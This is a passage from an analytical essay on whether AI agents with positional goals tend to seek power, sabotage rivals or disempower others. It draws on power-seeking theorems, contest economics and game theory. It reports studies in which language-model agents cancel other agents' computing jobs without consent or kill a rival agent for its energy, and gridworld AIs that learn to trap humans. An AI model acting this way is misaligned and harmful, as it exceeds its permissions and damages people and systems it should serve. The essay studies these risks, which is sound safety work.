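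The theorems are most informative when an agent has a real chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility cannot be in a better situation than this. Near-absolute power is nearly as good, so most agents would have reason to seek it unless they were already doing well or would lose a great deal by trying.

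An agent's goal can affect how much it values its present situation, and so whether it should try to gain power. Suppose success would give the agent its best outcome, worth 1, and failure its worst, worth 0. It should then try if its chance of success is greater than the value of its present situation. A rank-based agent that is level with its only rival, and values that at ½, needs a chance better than 50%. If it is permanently behind, any chance is enough, and if it is securely ahead, it shouldn't try at all. Something its rival does could therefore move it from having no reason to try to having nothing to lose. An agent with an absolute goal might value its present situation at 0.9 or at 0.1, depending on how much it wants, but a rival's success would change that value only if it also affected what the agent itself could get.

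Tarsney expects the theorems to be less informative about a world with many powerful agents, where no agent can hope for anything close to absolute power. This limits the theorems' use for positional goals, which could make the most difference in such a world.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that facts about permutations tell us much about behaviour. He imagines an agent in the environment with three exits that values shutdown at 3, the two further states on the left at 2 each, the two on the right at 1 each, and everything else at 0. This agent will shut itself down, even though most permutations of its values would make it avoid shutdown. Thorstad calls talk of permutations "motivationally inert" because the agent acts on the values it has.

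Defenders might answer that this agent is lucky to have its values and could easily have had others. Thorstad replies with himself as the example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have ended up with those values, given his upbringing and his capacity to learn. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations of his values that would make him a criminal, but it does not make him any more likely to become one.

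This objection is especially strong for positional goals. Suppose a company trains an agent to beat its competitors. The agent might come to want the largest possible lead, or compare itself with the wrong agents. It is very unlikely to end up wanting to lose, because an agent that kept losing would do badly in training. The likely mistakes also aren't permutations. A permutation rearranges the rewards 1, ½ and 0, while wanting the largest possible lead requires a different reward for every size of lead.

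In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes a related complaint that he calls designer neutrality. We want to know what agents will do given the choices their designers actually make, and we can't learn that from a theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

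Replacing the counting with probabilities requires an assumption that fails in the contest between two rivals. The proof pairs each reward function that favours fewer options with one that favours more. If training is at least as likely to produce the second member of every pair as the first, agents will probably keep their options open. That might be a reasonable assumption when nobody has any idea what goal training will produce. In the contest, however, the pair consists of an agent that most wants to be ahead and one that most wants to be level, and a company that trains for winning is much more likely to get the agent that wants to be ahead.

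I think the best reply is to drop permutations and rely on Proposition 2.

Proposition 2 covers every positional agent, even Thorstad's shutdown-seeking agent, which would welcome the ability to bring about any outcome more reliably because that would include shutdown. The result doesn't depend on which other goals the agent might have had. But Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely have the form the proposition requires, because most of them open some possibilities and close others.

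Thorstad also questions counting states. He imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders could accept this, but then designers would have an easy way to make agents safe. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same, but then it is unclear why the number of states should have mattered for shutdown.

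Counting states can be misleading when an agent's goal is based on rank. If the agent has two rivals and ties are impossible, it can only come first, second or third, however many states the world has. An economic boom might create thousands of new ways for all three to be rich, but the agent would still care about only three outcomes.

### Options and other agents

Even if agents keep their options open, they won't necessarily take power from others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but don't prove it. Thorstad objects that their theorems are about options and shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe depends on a claim about disempowering humanity.

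In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives reasons to doubt that the gap can be closed. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are random, so that how much it likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes another. In a single decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. But over a series of decisions, it tends to favour choices that allow more choices later. For example, if it can take one prize today or wait and choose from four others, there is an 80% chance that its favourite is one of the later prizes.

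But Gallow argues that this tendency may not lead the agent to get rid of people. Other deliberating agents tend to force more decisions on it, so a future without humans might offer it fewer choices. Favouring further choices is also different from favouring survival. Suppose the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. More of its possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires will often prefer to play. Gallow also finds that if the agent's desires follow a normal distribution, it leans towards acts that leave less to chance. Trying to eliminate humanity could leave a great deal to chance, because the result would depend on how people responded.

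Gallow's results don't tell us how positional agents tend to behave, because his random agent is very unlike a positional one. If we learn that a positional agent likes having 12 units while its rival has 10, we can make a good guess about whether it would like having 22 while its rival has 20. Gallow's assumptions rule out such inferences. His doubts about options also give little reason to think a positional agent's rivals are safe, because an agent with a difference-based goal gains from a rival's loss whether or not the loss opens up new options.

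An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), which Thorstad also criticises, makes this easy to see. Its universe consists of regions of bits, and each bit is on, off or ruined. An agent gains a unit of energy by ruining a bit that is on, and can spend a unit to turn on a bit that is off. The agent gives each region a weight and wants to maximise the weighted number of bits that are on.

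Suppose the agent's own region has 6 bits on and 4 off, and its rival's region has 8 on and 2 off. An agent with an absolute goal gives its own region a weight of 1 and its rival's a weight of 0. It ruins 4 of its rival's bits to turn on the rest of its own, and gains nothing from ruining the other 4. An agent with a difference-based goal gives its rival's region a weight of −1, so it ruins all 8. Any negative weight, however small, would have the same effect, because the model has no penalty for ruining a bit. The model's weights can't represent a rank-based goal, but an agent that only wanted to be ahead could do less damage than the agent with the absolute goal, because it could stop after ruining 2 bits, when it would lead by 8 to 6.

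Tarsney leaves open how seeking power for oneself relates to disempowering others. An agent can have power in his sense without reducing anyone else's. In his example, a group of friends ordering pizza are all so meek that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one of them can have the power to get its way only if the others lack the power to prevent it. Two agents that each want to be ahead of the other are always in this position, whereas two agents with absolute goals may both be able to get everything they want.

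Other agents can also be useful, but this matters less to a positional agent. Suppose A and B hold 10 units each. If they cooperate, each ends up with 20. If they fight, the winner ends up with 12 and the loser with 8, and each is equally likely to win. A can also disempower B without using any units, which leaves B at 10 and lets A choose to end up with 8, 10 or 12. A should cooperate if it wants as many units as possible. If it only wants to have more than B, it does better to disempower B and take 12, because cooperation would leave them tied.

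If the outcomes record only A's holdings, disempowering B gives A some new options but removes others, because A can no longer get 20. An agent that wants as many units as possible will therefore cooperate. If the outcomes record only A's position, disempowering B removes no options. Before disempowering B, A could be level for certain or take an even chance of being ahead or behind. Afterwards, it can have any of the three for certain, which is absolute power over its position. Proposition 1 then applies, so an agent that wants to be ahead will disempower B. With a mixed goal, cooperation is worth 20 − 20β to A and disempowering B is worth 12 − 10β, so A disempowers B only if β is above 0.8, which is twice the average weight on relative income in the Costa Rican survey.

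For agents in general, then, whether disempowering others is a convergent goal depends on how often others obstruct them and how often others are useful to them. Tarsney asks for formal work to identify when disempowerment is a convergent goal, and Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand "if, when, or why" POWER-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

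## Power when several agents compete

In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner extended Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, to several agents and found a case in which power has to be scarce. In their version, an agent's POWER depends on what the others do. Hold the others' strategies fixed, give the agent each of its possible goals in turn, and find the highest payoff it could expect from any action. Its POWER is the average of these payoffs:

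POWER(i) = E[max f(t, a, σ)]

Here t is agent i's goal, a is its action, σ is the other agents' strategies and f is i's expected payoff. The maximum is over i's actions, and the average E is over its goals. Someone working on a project has the most POWER if her colleagues would do whatever she wanted, and the least if they would all work against her.

The theorem is about constant-sum games. If the agents' payoffs always add up to c, their POWERs add up to at least c. They add up to exactly c when the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and only then. The proof takes four steps:

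1. Whatever an agent's goal, its best action earns at least as much as the strategy it is actually using. Its POWER is therefore at least as large as its expected payoff.
2. This holds for every agent, so the POWERs add up to at least the sum of the expected payoffs.
3. In a constant-sum game the payoffs add up to c in every outcome, so the expected payoffs add up to c too.
4. The POWERs add up to exactly c only if no agent could do better by changing its own action, whatever its goal, in other words at a Nash equilibrium.

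Suppose two beginners play chess, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, so c is 0. Each makes mistakes that would let the other win by switching to perfect play. Each therefore has a POWER of about 1, and the sum is about 2. If both played perfectly, neither could gain by changing her play, and the sum would fall to 0.

An agent's own strategy doesn't appear in the formula, so an agent that starts to play better gains no POWER. The others lose some, because they can no longer profit from its mistakes. Stavrianos infers that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. Total POWER is highest when everyone plays badly, but this doesn't make the players better off, since two beginners may both have the chance to win a game that only one of them can win.

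The agents' goals can't vary independently, because their payoffs must add up to c whatever those goals are. If the organiser of a vending contest tosses a coin to decide whether profits or sales will count, both agents' goals change together, and one agent's lead is still the other's deficit. If each agent tossed its own coin, the total would no longer be fixed.

Turner later added a warning that the post treats reward functions as goals, which he now considers a misconception about how AI training works. The theorem still holds for agents that want the payoffs in question, but we can't use it to predict what a trained system will want.

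### Why purely positional agents always play a constant-sum game

The three agents with 10, 8 and 2 units were playing a constant-sum game whenever they shared a purely positional goal. The same is true of any fixed group of agents, whatever its size, so the theorem applies there too. Shares add up to 100% as long as there is something to share. Leads over the average of the others add up to zero, because each unit an agent holds adds 1 to its own lead and subtracts 1/N from the lead of each of the N others. For ranks, each pair of agents adds 1/N to the total, whether or not the two are tied. A group of n = N + 1 agents has nN/2 pairs, so the rank scores always add up to n/2.

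Economists use this property to study firms. In an example from *On the relation between Sion's minimax theorem and existence of Nash equilibrium* (2018), each of four firms maximises its own profit minus the average profit of the other three. *Nash equilibrium in asymmetric multi-players zero-sum game with two strategic variables* (2018) explicitly treats a similar market as a four-player zero-sum game, which is a constant-sum game with a total of zero.

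Some goals that look very similar fall outside the theorem because the agents' scores don't add up to a constant. Suppose three agents hold 10, 8 and 2 units, and each wants the largest lead over its strongest rival. Their scores are 2, −2 and −8, which add up to −8. If the third agent loses its 2 units, the total falls to −10. The total also varies if one agent compares itself with others who don't compare themselves with it. For example, an AI agent that wanted to be richer than people who didn't care about its wealth would not be in a constant-sum game with them, although it would still gain from their losses.

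If two agents have positional goals, each valuing its lead over the other, their game is zero-sum because the two leads always add up to zero. *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2011) proves the converse for symmetric games, in which both players have the same options and would swap payoffs if they swapped actions. Every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is a relative-payoff game, meaning that each player's payoff equals its lead over the other in some symmetric game. Halving every payoff in the original game produces that other game. In rock-paper-scissors, the winner's 1 and the loser's −1 become ½ and −½, so their leads are 1 and −1, the same as the original payoffs.

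In symmetric two-player situations, difference-based goals create no new form of conflict. Two agents with absolute goals can face the same game if they compete for positional goods in Hirsch's sense, though they needn't care how they compare with each other. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010), an earlier version of the paper, points out that players in a relative-payoff game compare themselves with each other by definition, while players in zero-sum games generally need not.

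### A game of building and sabotage

Positional goals matter more when the total can grow. Suppose two agents each choose between building, which earns 3 units, and sabotage, which earns 2 and reduces the other agent's holdings by 2. The figures are illustrative, and how much agents would give up to sabotage each other depends on how much they lose for each unit of harm.

| | B builds | B sabotages |
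|---|---|---|
| A builds | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 2 |
| A sabotages | A 2, B 1 | A 0, B 0 |

An agent with an absolute goal builds, because building earns it 1 unit more than sabotage whatever the other agent does. Two such agents get 3 each. An agent with a difference-based goal chooses sabotage, because it loses 1 unit but takes 2 from its rival, which improves its lead by 1 whatever the rival does. Two such agents get 0 each, and neither is ahead. Rank-based agents would also choose sabotage here, because an agent that sabotages a builder earns 2 while the builder earns 1.

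Each agent has only one possible goal in this game, so its POWER is the best payoff it could get, given what the other agent does.

| What the agents do | POWER with absolute goals | POWER with difference-based goals | Sum with difference-based goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 1 | 2 |
| A sabotages, B builds | A 3, B 1 | A 1, B 0 | 1 |
| Both sabotage | A 1, B 1 | A 0, B 0 | 0 |

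As the theorem requires, the sum in the last column is never negative and is zero only at the equilibrium. Sabotage reduces the other agent's POWER under absolute goals too, from 3 to 1. It doesn't increase the saboteur's own POWER under either kind of goal, but only the agents with difference-based goals have a reason to do it.

Making cooperation more profitable wouldn't change the agents' choices. If each received another 100 units whenever both built, their leads would stay the same, so both would still choose sabotage. Each would end up with 0 instead of the 103 they would get if both built.

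An agent with a mixed goal chooses sabotage if its relative weight β is above 0.5, because it gives up 1 unit to take 2 from its rival. An agent with the average weight on income in the Costa Rican survey, 0.40, would build. Two agents with a β between 0.5 and 1 both choose sabotage, and each scores lower on its own goal than if both had built. At 0.6, each scores 0 instead of 1.2. Purely difference-based agents score the same in both cases, because neither has a lead.

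Duersch and colleagues describe almost the same game in their 2010 version, except that each player gets 4 when both take the productive action. They use it to illustrate an idea from evolutionary game theory, that a strategy is stable in a small population if a player who uses it never ends up behind an opponent who does something else. Only the destructive action is stable in their game, although the productive one earns more whatever the opponent does. They add that players who copy whoever did best often settle on stable strategies. A population of imitators could end up in mutual sabotage even if none of them wanted a lead.

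### Harris and Suo's gridworlds

Two agents with absolute goals have no reason for conflict in the build-or-sabotage game, but they may have one elsewhere. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo tested how agents with unrelated goals affect each other's POWER. In their first two-agent experiment, a "human" and an "AI" moved around a three-by-three grid. They could share a cell, so there were 81 joint states. Each agent's reward in each state was a random number between 0 and 1.

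For each of many random reward functions, the human agent first learned the best policy while the AI agent moved at random. The experimenters then froze the human's policy and let the AI learn its best policy against it. They chose this order because they expect powerful AI systems to learn so much faster than people that people's behavior will seem fixed by comparison. Finally, they calculated each agent's POWER in every joint state and measured the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that the agents valued states exactly alike, and a negative correlation would mean that states good for one agent tended to be bad for the other.

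When the two agents always had identical rewards, the correlation between their POWER was 1, and the human's POWER was higher when the AI had more options. When their rewards were unrelated, the correlation was about −0.5, and the human had the most POWER in the centre of the grid with the AI stuck in a corner. The AI's POWER, however, hardly depended on where the human was. Harris and Suo also mixed the two cases, and found that the correlation in POWER rose to zero only when the correlation between the rewards reached about 0.2.

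In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) repeated the experiment with unrelated rewards in a maze of 31 cells. They compared short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) with far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99), and tried a rule that stopped the agents from sharing a cell.

| Maze experiment | Joint states | Correlation in POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, can share a cell | 961 | −0.54 |
| Short-sighted, can't share a cell | 930 | −0.45 |
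| Far-sighted, can share a cell | 961 | −0.32 |
| Far-sighted, can't share a cell | 930 | −0.45 |

The rule reduced conflict between short-sighted agents, because both had less POWER when they stood next to each other, so both did better to keep apart. It increased conflict between far-sighted agents. The AI had the most POWER when the human was inside a dead-end corridor in one corner of the maze and the AI was close enough to block the way out. Signs of this blocking option appeared fairly abruptly at discount factors somewhere above 0.9.

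These agents had no positional goals, but most didn't have absolute goals either. Each reward depended on where both agents were, so the human faced a new set of rewards whenever the AI moved. If each agent had cared only about its own cell, and they could share cells, neither could have affected the other and the correlation would have been zero. The negative correlations without the blocking rule therefore come from goals that depend on the other agent's position in arbitrary ways. Blocking could also create conflict between agents with absolute goals, but Harris and Suo didn't test that case separately.

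They didn't test directly opposed goals either, but the result follows from their definitions. If the AI's reward in every state were 1 minus the human's, the two POWERs would add up to 1 in every state, so their correlation would be −1 in any maze. Two agents with the same kind of purely positional goal are opposed in this way, so on this measure they would be in complete conflict. Agents with unrelated goals reached about half that level of conflict or less.

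The frozen human policy limits what these results show. The human agent learns its policy while the AI moves at random, and it can't adapt, retaliate or bargain once the AI has learned to exploit it. Real people and other AI agents would do all three. Harris and Suo froze the policy partly because a game can have several Nash equilibria, which would leave POWER without a single value. They describe their evidence as anecdotal rather than systematic, and in early tests the AI's starting policy affected the results fairly strongly. Harris also concludes that agents with unrelated goals become competitive, but claims this only for "the settings we looked at".

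### Conflict between agents that don't want a lead

Later experiments also found that agents without a positional goal can harm others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an AI assistant in small gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's influence over what happened next and gave it no goal concerning the bystander. In 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence than it would have had beside an assistant that acted at random. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. The user and the bystander again followed fixed policies, so this study also leaves out any response from the victim.

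Language models also compete over scarce resources. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), between 4 and 16 agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Each agent worked for a different researcher and could cancel the other agents' jobs. OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen cancelled or shut down others' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run on average, and Claude Opus 5 never did. But runs with such interference usually completed work of greater total value, so some of these agents may have been making room for more important jobs. Inaction was also a serious problem, as only a quarter of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents in teams of 16 did anything.

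In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested agents under harsher scarcity. They placed two agents side by side in a simulated world, with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. An agent died when it ran out, and could kill the other to take its energy. The agents had no assigned goal. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in 50%, and five other models never did. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 17%. All eight models are now far behind the frontier, and judging by the percentages, each seems to have had only about six trials, so the differences between models matter more than the exact rates.

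Agents can also cooperate when they can all gain from it. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language models played a game about sharing a network and another about how much competing firms should produce. They tended to cooperate instead of playing the Nash equilibrium when their instructions covered several rounds and described the game as non-zero-sum, though the result depended on the prompt and the model. That description would be false for two purely positional agents, because one can gain only if the other loses.

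How much conflict a positional goal adds thus depends on whether the agents could all have got what they wanted without it. It accounts for all of the conflict in the build-or-sabotage game, but adds none when two agents divide a fixed total. The shared computing budget is closer to the fixed total, but people could change that by buying more computing power. If the budget covered every job, an agent that only wanted to finish its own jobs would have no reason to cancel anyone else's, but an agent that wanted to finish more jobs than the others would still have one.

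### Coalitions of positional agents

With three or more agents, even a constant-sum game leaves room for cooperation. Suppose A, B and C all have difference-based goals, and each can either build or sabotage one rival. If A sabotages C, A gives up 1 unit and C loses 2, which lowers the average of A's two rivals by 1, so A's lead doesn't change. In a group of four, the same sabotage would shrink A's lead, because C's loss would lower the rivals' average by only two thirds of a unit. Positional agents have less reason to attack a single rival when they have many.

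But when A sabotages C, B's lead grows by 1.5, because both of B's rivals become poorer. So A and B can gain by attacking C together. If they do this while C builds, A and B get 2 each and C loses 1. A and B are then each 1.5 ahead of the average of the other two, and C is 3 behind. If sabotage earned slightly less than 2, A and B would both still gain from the joint attack, but each would prefer to build and let the other sabotage C.

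Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of problem in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. In their Matching game, three players each choose one of two actions. If all three choose the same action, each gets a third of the prize. If one player's action differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get half each. Matching is an equilibrium because no player can gain by switching alone, so the three POWERs add up to exactly 1. Yet two players who switch together raise their payoffs from a third to a half and leave the third player with nothing. The POWER theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only what each agent could gain by changing its own action.

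Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player zero-sum games and found that in 54% of them, a third player who stuck to a fixed strategy could put the other two in this kind of dilemma. In the Matching game, two simple agents that learned independently ended up copying the third player, so each player got one third of the payoff. An agent that switched before its partner would have got nothing. In a toy model of economic competition, learning agents did better when they could offer each other contracts about their future actions.

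## How much positional agents spend on winning and on sabotage

The agents in the build-or-sabotage game had only two actions, so the game can't measure how much a positional agent would spend to win. Economists study that question with contests, in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize and can't recover what they spend. When several firms lobby for one government licence, for example, they all pay their lobbyists but only one gets the licence.

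In the standard model, which the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, an agent's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending, as in a raffle. An agent that spends $30 against a rival's $10 wins three times out of four. Economists have solved this model for both absolute and difference-based goals, but with lobbyists, firms and animals in mind rather than AI agents.

### Two agents and one prize

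Suppose A spends x and B spends y on a prize worth V. If A has an absolute goal, it wants the highest expected profit:

Vx / (x + y) − x

An extra dollar of spending by A raises its expected winnings by Vy / (x + y)² dollars, so A should keep spending until this gain falls to one dollar. If B has the same goal, both spend the same amount in equilibrium. Setting y equal to x turns the condition into V / (4x) = 1, so each agent spends V/4.

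If A has a mixed goal, it also counts B's profit against itself, with a weight of β. Whatever A adds to its own chance of winning, it takes away from B's. A therefore gains from its own better chance and, to the extent of β, from B's worse one. It behaves as if its goal were absolute and the prize were worth (1 + β)V. When both agents have the same β, each spends

(1 + β)V / 4

This is a special case of a result in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest* (Milchtaich and Zahojay, 2023). The paper gives each agent a weight r on the other's profit, where r = −β, and calls a negative r "spite". The table applies the formula to a prize of $100.

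| β | Each agent spends | Total spending | Each agent's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| 0.4 | $35 | $70 | $15 |
| 0.5 | $37.50 | $75 | $12.50 |
| 1 | $50 | $100 | $0 |

Two purely difference-based agents together spend the full value of the prize, and neither has a better chance of winning than if both had spent $25. With a β of 0.4, the average weight on income in the Costa Rican survey, they together spend 70% of the prize's value.

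Milchtaich and Zahojay point out that agent A will spend the same amount whether it minds only B getting the prize or minds how rich B ends up, because the two differ only in B's costs, which A can't control. They also prove that when both agents become more spiteful, both spend more and their joint profit falls, even if one has lower costs. In some other kinds of competition, such as when two firms choose how much to produce, a little mutual spite can leave both richer.

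Suppose A is purely difference-based and B has an absolute goal. A then acts as if the prize were worth $200. In equilibrium, A spends $44.44 and wins two times out of three. B responds by competing slightly less hard than it would if both had absolute goals, and spends $22.22. A gives up a little money to get ahead of B. Its expected profit is $22.22, compared with $25 if both had absolute goals, while B's is only $11.11.

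### More rivals

With n agents in the contest, an agent with an absolute goal spends V(n − 1)/n² and a difference-based agent spends V/n. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, explains the difference by what each agent has at stake. An agent with an absolute goal gains V if it wins and nothing if it loses. If a difference-based agent loses, one of its rivals gains V, which raises the average payoff of its n − 1 rivals by V/(n − 1). Winning rather than losing is therefore worth nV/(n − 1) to a difference-based agent, and it spends as if that were the prize.

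For a mixed goal, the stake is V(1 + β/(n − 1)), so the agent spends a fraction β/(n − 1) more than it would with an absolute goal. This increase shrinks as the number of rivals, n − 1, grows. A weight of β = 0.4 adds 40% to spending when there is one rival, but only about 4% when there are nine.

However, this depends on the agent comparing itself with the average. The last column of the next table gives an illustrative calculation for agents that start level and want the largest lead over whichever rival ends up best off. Such an agent ends up V ahead if it wins and V behind the winner if it loses, however many other losers there are. Its stake is always 2V, so it spends twice as much as an agent with an absolute goal.

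| Agents | Absolute goal | Lead over the average | Extra spending compared with absolute | Lead over the best-placed rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 | $50 | 100% | $50 |
| 3 | $22.22 | $33.33 | 50% | $44.44 |
| 5 | $16 | $20 | 25% | $32 |
| 10 | $9 | $10 | 11% | $18 |

Ten agents that compare themselves with the average spend a total of $100 competing for a $100 prize, not much more than the $90 that ten agents with absolute goals would spend. If they compare themselves with the best-placed rival instead, they spend $180.

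Rank-based agents can spend even more. Suppose two of them have $80 each and compete for the $100 prize. The winner will end up richer than the loser, no matter how much either spends. Spending therefore can't lower an agent's rank, and it raises the chance of winning, so both agents spend all $80. This no longer holds if they can spend more than the prize is worth, because the winner could then end up poorer than the loser. Two difference-based agents in this contest would each spend $50 and keep $30.

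All these calculations count spending as a loss. The agents do lose it, but other people may benefit. For example, if the contest is a race to develop a medicine, the extra spending might produce the medicine sooner.

### Paying more than the prize is worth

In Tullock's more general model, an agent's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to a power k:

x^k / (x^k + y^k)

A larger k makes a small advantage in spending more decisive. If A spends twice as much as B, A's odds of winning are 2 to 1 when k is 1 and 4 to 1 when k is 2. Each agent spends k times the amounts given above. These formulas hold as long as k is no greater than n/(n − 1), which is 2 when there are two agents.

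Difference-based agents therefore spend kV in total, however many of them there are. When k is above 1, they spend more than the prize is worth, which economists call overdissipation. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, reached this result by asking which level of spending is evolutionarily stable in a small population. Difference-based agents would choose that same level. Duersch and colleagues used a similar method for building and sabotage.

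Suppose two agents, A and B, compete for $100 and k is 1.5. If they have absolute goals, each spends $37.50. If they have difference-based goals, each spends $75 and loses $25 on average. A doesn't drop out to avoid this loss because B, still spending $75, would then win the prize and finish $25 ahead of A. If both spend $75, neither can expect to finish ahead, so A prefers an average loss of $25 to breaking even while B gains $25. An agent with an absolute goal would never accept an expected loss, because it can always spend nothing and break even.

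Leininger, who helped prove the overdissipation result, later argued that the word is misleading. Each agent has nV/(n − 1) at stake, which he calls the transfer value of the prize, and he proves that total spending never exceeds this amount. In the example, the transfer value is $200 and the two agents spend $150 in total. The argument explains why the agents' behaviour is rational, but the contest is no less wasteful, because they still spend $150 on a $100 prize.

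He also observes that in some contests the losers have to pay for the prize, as when one group lobbies for a subsidy and the government taxes the other groups to fund it. If the losers share the cost equally, each becomes V/(n − 1) poorer. An agent with an absolute goal then has the same amount at stake as a difference-based agent has in an ordinary contest, and it spends the same amount. So heavy spending isn't evidence of a positional goal when agents are fighting over each other's property.

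Leininger goes further and argues that all contests in nature are like this, because nothing comes from outside and whatever the winner takes is no longer available to the others. I don't think this holds for unclaimed resources. If an agent with an absolute goal fails to win an unclaimed asteroid, it misses a chance to become richer but is no poorer than before.

He also works out what happens when the highest spender always wins, as in an auction where even the losers must pay their bids. Being predictable is a disadvantage in such a contest, so the agents choose their bids at random. For a $100 prize, two agents with absolute goals bid anything from $0 to $100, and $50 on average. Two difference-based agents bid anything from $0 to $200, and $100 on average, so each bids more than the prize is worth about half the time.

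Agents often don't know how many rivals they will face, but *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) shows that this uncertainty doesn't change the ratio of a difference-based agent's spending to that of an agent with an absolute goal. If each of n potential contestants takes part with some fixed probability, the ratio for agents that take part is still n/(n − 1). When agents can choose whether to pay a fee to enter, difference-based agents are at least as likely to enter as agents with absolute goals, and they spend more once they have entered. The fees and the spending together can then exceed the value of the prize even when k is below 1.

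People in laboratory contests also tend to spend more than an agent with an absolute goal should. They may do so partly because they want to beat each other, but Gu and colleagues mention other explanations. Roman Sheremeta tested several in an eight-part experiment and found that impulsiveness mattered most. Another team could explain the overspending in its own experiment by assuming that people care about relative profit and enjoy winning for its own sake. An AI agent that overspends might also be calculating badly or might value the win itself.

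### When it pays to cut a rival down

So far, agents could only spend on their own chances. They may also be able to use the same resources for sabotage.

Suppose a unit of spending either raises an agent's own holdings by g or cuts one rival's holdings by l. The following rule is a simple calculation and doesn't come from a published study. Raising its own holdings increases a difference-based agent's lead by g. Cutting one rival lowers the average of its n − 1 rivals by l/(n − 1), so its lead increases by that amount. It therefore prefers sabotage when

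l > (n − 1)g

An agent with a mixed goal values the cut at only βl/(n − 1), so it prefers sabotage only if l is greater than (n − 1)g/β. An agent with an absolute goal never prefers sabotage here, because it gains nothing from the cut. The table shows how much damage a unit of spending must do for sabotage to be the better choice, if the same unit could have raised the agent's own holdings by 1.

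| Agents in the group | Difference-based goal | Mixed goal, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 22.5 |

These thresholds rise quickly, but destroying things often takes far fewer resources than making them. A warehouse that took a year to build and fill can be burned down in an hour. The returns on an agent's own investments also tend to fall as it uses up the best opportunities. An agent with an absolute goal stops investing once a unit of spending brings back less than a unit. A difference-based agent in a group of five will keep spending on sabotage as long as each unit destroys more than 4 units of a rival's holdings.

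A large group is no safer from sabotage than a small one if an agent can damage all its rivals at once, for example by disabling a service that they all use but it doesn't. Cutting every rival by l increases its lead by the full l, so it prefers sabotage whenever l is greater than g. This fits an experiment by Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch, in which the number of contestants had no effect on sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, attribute that result to the experiment's design, in which each act of sabotage reduced every opponent's output.

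A rank-based agent with one close rival may turn to sabotage far sooner than a difference-based one. Suppose A holds 100 units, B holds 103 and eight others hold 60 or less. A can either add 2 units to its own holdings or cut one rival's by 4. If A is difference-based, it will add the 2 units, because cutting B's holdings would improve its lead over the average of the others by only 0.44. If A is rank-based, it will cut B to 99, because that puts it in first place, while adding 2 units would leave it in second. The eight weaker agents don't affect this choice. But if another agent held 104, cutting B alone wouldn't put A first, and A would have more reason to build up its own holdings, because its own gains improve its position against every rival.

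The two kinds of agent also sabotage different rivals. One that wants a lead over the average will attack whoever is easiest to harm, while one that wants to be first has to attack the rivals that could beat it. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that in most models with three or more contestants and a single prize, the strongest contestant suffers the most sabotage. If everyone except the last gets a prize, the contestants sabotage the weakest instead, because each needs only one other to finish below it.

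### Who gains from sabotage

When A weakens B, B's other rivals gain too, as they did when three agents could build or sabotage. In a group of ten difference-based agents, cutting B by 9 units raises the lead of A and of each of the eight bystanders by 1 unit, but only A spends resources on it. Sabotage therefore resembles a public good such as street lighting, which people are tempted to leave to their neighbours.

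The more contestants there are, the smaller the saboteur's share of the benefit from sabotage. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, therefore concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, meaning that it occurs mainly in contests with few contestants. He was writing about lobbyists, who needn't care about their position, but the reasoning applies to both positional and non-positional agents. Adding contestants normally raises total spending, but it may not when sabotage is possible.

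Agents that can act together don't have this problem. Suppose m of the n agents form a coalition and want to increase the sum of their leads over the average. Cutting an outsider raises every member's lead, while an investment by one member lowers the leads of the others. The coalition prefers sabotage when

l > g(n − m)/m

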